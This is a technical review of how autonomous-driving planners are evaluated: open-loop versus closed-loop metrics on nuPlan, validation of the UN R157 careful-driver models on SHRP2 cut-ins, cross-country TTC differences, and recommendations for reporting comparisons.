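In an open-loop test, a planner can do well without taking any account of traffic. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, showed this on nuPlan. They built PDM-Open, a small neural network that receives only the car's own motion over the past two seconds and the centre line of the lane along its route. It ignores every other road user. They compared it with learned planners and with planners that follow fixed rules, in 1,118 scenarios. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner forecasts the human's position and heading over eight seconds. The two closed-loop scores measure actual driving in simulation, among traffic that either replays the recording or reacts to the planner:

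| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned, blind to traffic | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, learned forecast | 84 | 93 | 92 |
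| Copy of the human's drive | – | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open, the blind network, made the most accurate forecasts while being among the worst at driving. In one scenario, the IDM planner chose a different lane from the human, so its forecast error was large, though it stayed on the road. PDM-Open forecast the human's lane correctly, but its small errors accumulated and it drifted off the road.

The clearest evidence comes from two changes that Dauner and colleagues made to rule-based planners. When they cut the IDM planner's maximum acceleration from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s², its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, but its two closed-loop scores fell from 76 to 66 and from 77 to 54. They also turned PDM-Closed into PDM-Hybrid by letting a learned network correct the plan beyond two seconds. The simulator moves the car using only the first two seconds of the plan, so both planners drive identically,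 yet the open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84.

The recorded human drive scored 94 when the surrounding traffic replayed the recording, but 80 when the traffic reacted. A copied drive cannot adapt when other vehicles depart from the recording. Even an exact match, with zero error in TTC and acceleration, would therefore not guarantee good driving a few seconds after they did so.

The finding that rule-based planners beat learned ones has held up less well. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), by nuPlan's developers, notes that a version of the IDM also controls the reactive traffic, which may give an IDM planner an unfair advantage. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced this traffic with learned vehicles that interact more realistically, and rule-based planners no longer had an advantage. PDM-Closed also chooses its path with a scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's, and it never changes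 lanes.

The gap between forecasting and driving has held up better, including in software that plans from camera images:

- *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites work on such planners in which removing what the car sees left the reported open-loop errors almost unchanged, because the car's own speed and direction dominate them.
- In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), the plans of one model in runs that ended in a collision were a median of 1.2 m from the human's path, compared with 2.0 m in completed runs. Part of this could come from speed, because plans cover less distance in slow, dense traffic. But the study also adjusted the paths by only centimetres, and the closed-loop scores of two models rose by 16.5 and 9.5 points. One of these models ended up slightly further from the human path.
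- *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot to drive in scenes reconstructed from recordings. Longer training on human driving gave the smallest position error among the comparable variants, and also added the most scenes with a score of zero for a failure that was the software's fault.

*Lao Siji* also tested a planner that stopped at exactly the same place and for the same length of time as the human driver, and found no clear improvement. The other vehicles in the simulation replay their recorded movements, so if the planner's car moves off a little late, the vehicle behind runs into it. Some closed-loop failures are therefore caused by the simulation, which can make a planner look worse than it is.

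The best defence of open-loop testing is that it can measure more than distance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results from NAVSIM, whose score includes TTC and collisions, with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. The two overall scores ranked the eight methods with complete data in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match). Earlier work had found no reliable correlation between position errors and closed-loop scores.

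However, the study compared only eight methods and found clear exceptions to the ranking. NAVSIM's collision test correlated at only 0.45 with the closed-loop score, which could easily be chance with so few methods. Progress along the route was the strongest single predictor, at 0.83. Bench2Drive penalises slow driving and running out of time, so its score partly rewards speed, and a measure can predict that score well without predicting safety.

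### The "competent and careful" driver

The studies so far use recorded human driving as the standard, while European regulators have written a standard down. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways, and requires them to avoid collisions at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver could. It includes two computer models of this driver as guidance on which collisions are preventable. If the model driver would crash in a situation, the developer can argue that an automated vehicle should not fail the test for crashing there.

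*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) compared both models with real drivers in cut-ins. Only one earlier study had checked the models, and it used everyday driving from the highD dataset.

The first model, the competent and careful driver model, detects a cut-in when the other car has moved more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. It waits 1.15 seconds, then brakes at up to 7.6 m/s², but only if the TTC is below 2 seconds. The second, the fuzzy safety model, predicts whether the two paths will meet and brakes in proportion to the risk, at up to 4 m/s² for a developing risk and 6 m/s² for an imminent collision.

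The researchers narrowed 685 cut-in events in SHRP2 to 38 near-crashes by reviewing only part of the collection and excluding events with very slow traffic, curved roads, poor video, distracted drivers, or drivers who steered instead of braking. They reconstructed the motion of both cars and removed the human's braking, so that driver's car continued at constant speed. Then they let each model decide when to brake while the other car repeated its recorded path. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

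| | Competent and careful model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked later than the human | 27 | 10 |
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Even a half-second error amounts to 5 m of the gap at a closing speed of 10 m/s. The fixed delay is most harmful when the other car moves sideways quickly, as it did in all three crashes. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a centred car 1.8 m wide has 0.85 m on each side. If it drifts over at 0.5 m/s, it is about 0.1 m across the lane marking when the model starts to brake. At 1.5 m/s, it is 1.25 m across and in front of the model's car.

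The fuzzy safety model caused no crashes, but it reacted more than two seconds before the human in five events, and once braked for a car two lanes away. It could be too strict as a standard. Suppose another car wobbles slightly, and the model brakes where a careful person would not. If that car then suddenly cuts in, the model avoids a crash because it has already slowed down. The crash then counts as preventable, even though a careful person could not have prevented it.

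The comparison favours the human drivers because the researchers chose only near-crashes, which guaranteed that none of the 38 people crashed. The models might have avoided some real crashes that people did not. Olleja and colleagues recommend including crashes in future tests, to find the limits of what people can avoid. Even so, a model that is supposed to represent a careful driver should not crash where ordinary drivers braked in time. Two-thirds of these drivers were under 35, and therefore probably less experienced than average.

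### Which humans to match

Human drivers also differ from place to place. In a cross-cultural study, Lu and colleagues compared 100 randomly chosen cases from China with 100 from the US and found different TTC distributions. The Chinese distribution had peaks at 11.9 and 29.6 seconds, and the American one at 17 and 35 seconds.

A model trained only on German recordings had a root mean square error in TTC of 5.5 seconds against the Chinese data and 5.3 seconds against the American data. After the researchers adjusted it with 1.33% of the Chinese data, its error against the Chinese data fell to 1.8 seconds. With 2.2% of the American data, its error against the American data fell to 0.42 seconds. The same model can therefore look close to human or far from it, depending on which country's drivers it is compared with.

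Differences in driving culture probably explain only part of this. The German drivers mostly travelled at 15 to 45 m/s, while traffic in the other two countries moved at 0 to 25 m/s. The Chinese recordings are mainly of congested traffic, and the American ones come from NGSIM. To separate the effects of culture and congestion, a researcher would need to match speed, traffic density and road type across countries.

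The study's TTC is also unusual. It averages over vehicles in up to eight directions, and for each one adds two times:

time for one vehicle = forward distance ÷ |forward speed difference| + sideways distance ÷ |sideways speed difference|

The vertical bars remove the sign, so the forward part is 10 seconds for a car 20 m ahead whether it is approaching or pulling away at 2 m/s. Standard TTC would be 10 seconds if the car is approaching and infinite if it is pulling away. The peaks therefore can't show which country's drivers come closer to colliding, and they aren't comparable with a limit such as 1.5 seconds.

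The paper's acceleration figures need similar caution. It reports identical mean errors for the adjusted model in one example drive from China and one from the US, 0.0054 m/s² along the road and 0.0117 m/s² sideways, which suggests a copying mistake. If the paper averaged signed errors, such small values would also mean very little, because positive and negative errors would cancel.

### What a sound comparison would report

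These objections apply to reducing human recordings to one average. The recordings are still needed, because no other reference covers as wide a range of ordinary situations. They also revealed most of the faults described above, including the late braking of the driver model in Regulation 157, and produced the clear ranking in the study by Punzo and colleagues.

Researchers comparing models should therefore run every model in the same scenes and report how often each one matches the human driver more closely, by how much, and in which direction the models err. The human-to-human error should come from the same kind of road and the same region. Researchers comparing TTCs should also state the formula and the rule for infinite values.

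The shortest TTCs need separate figures. For example, *Senna-2* (2026) reports the share of simulated drives in which the minimum TTC stays above 1 second and above 2 seconds, alongside the rate of collisions that were the software's fault. Comparing such figures reliably requires many encounters. Suppose human drivers fall below 1 second in 1% of encounters and a model does so in 1.5%. In 1,000 encounters each, that would be about 10 and 15 cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 10,000 encounters each, it would be about 100 and 150 cases, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

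Finally, the comparison should include closed-loop tests. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with reactive traffic. *LaWanle* (2026) reports that good open-loop results do not carry over to safety-critical events, so the closed-loop tests should include near-crashes and crashes like those in SHRP2, with surrounding vehicles that can brake or make room. Since a closed-loop score may also reward speed, as Bench2Drive's does, the number of collisions should be reported alongside it.
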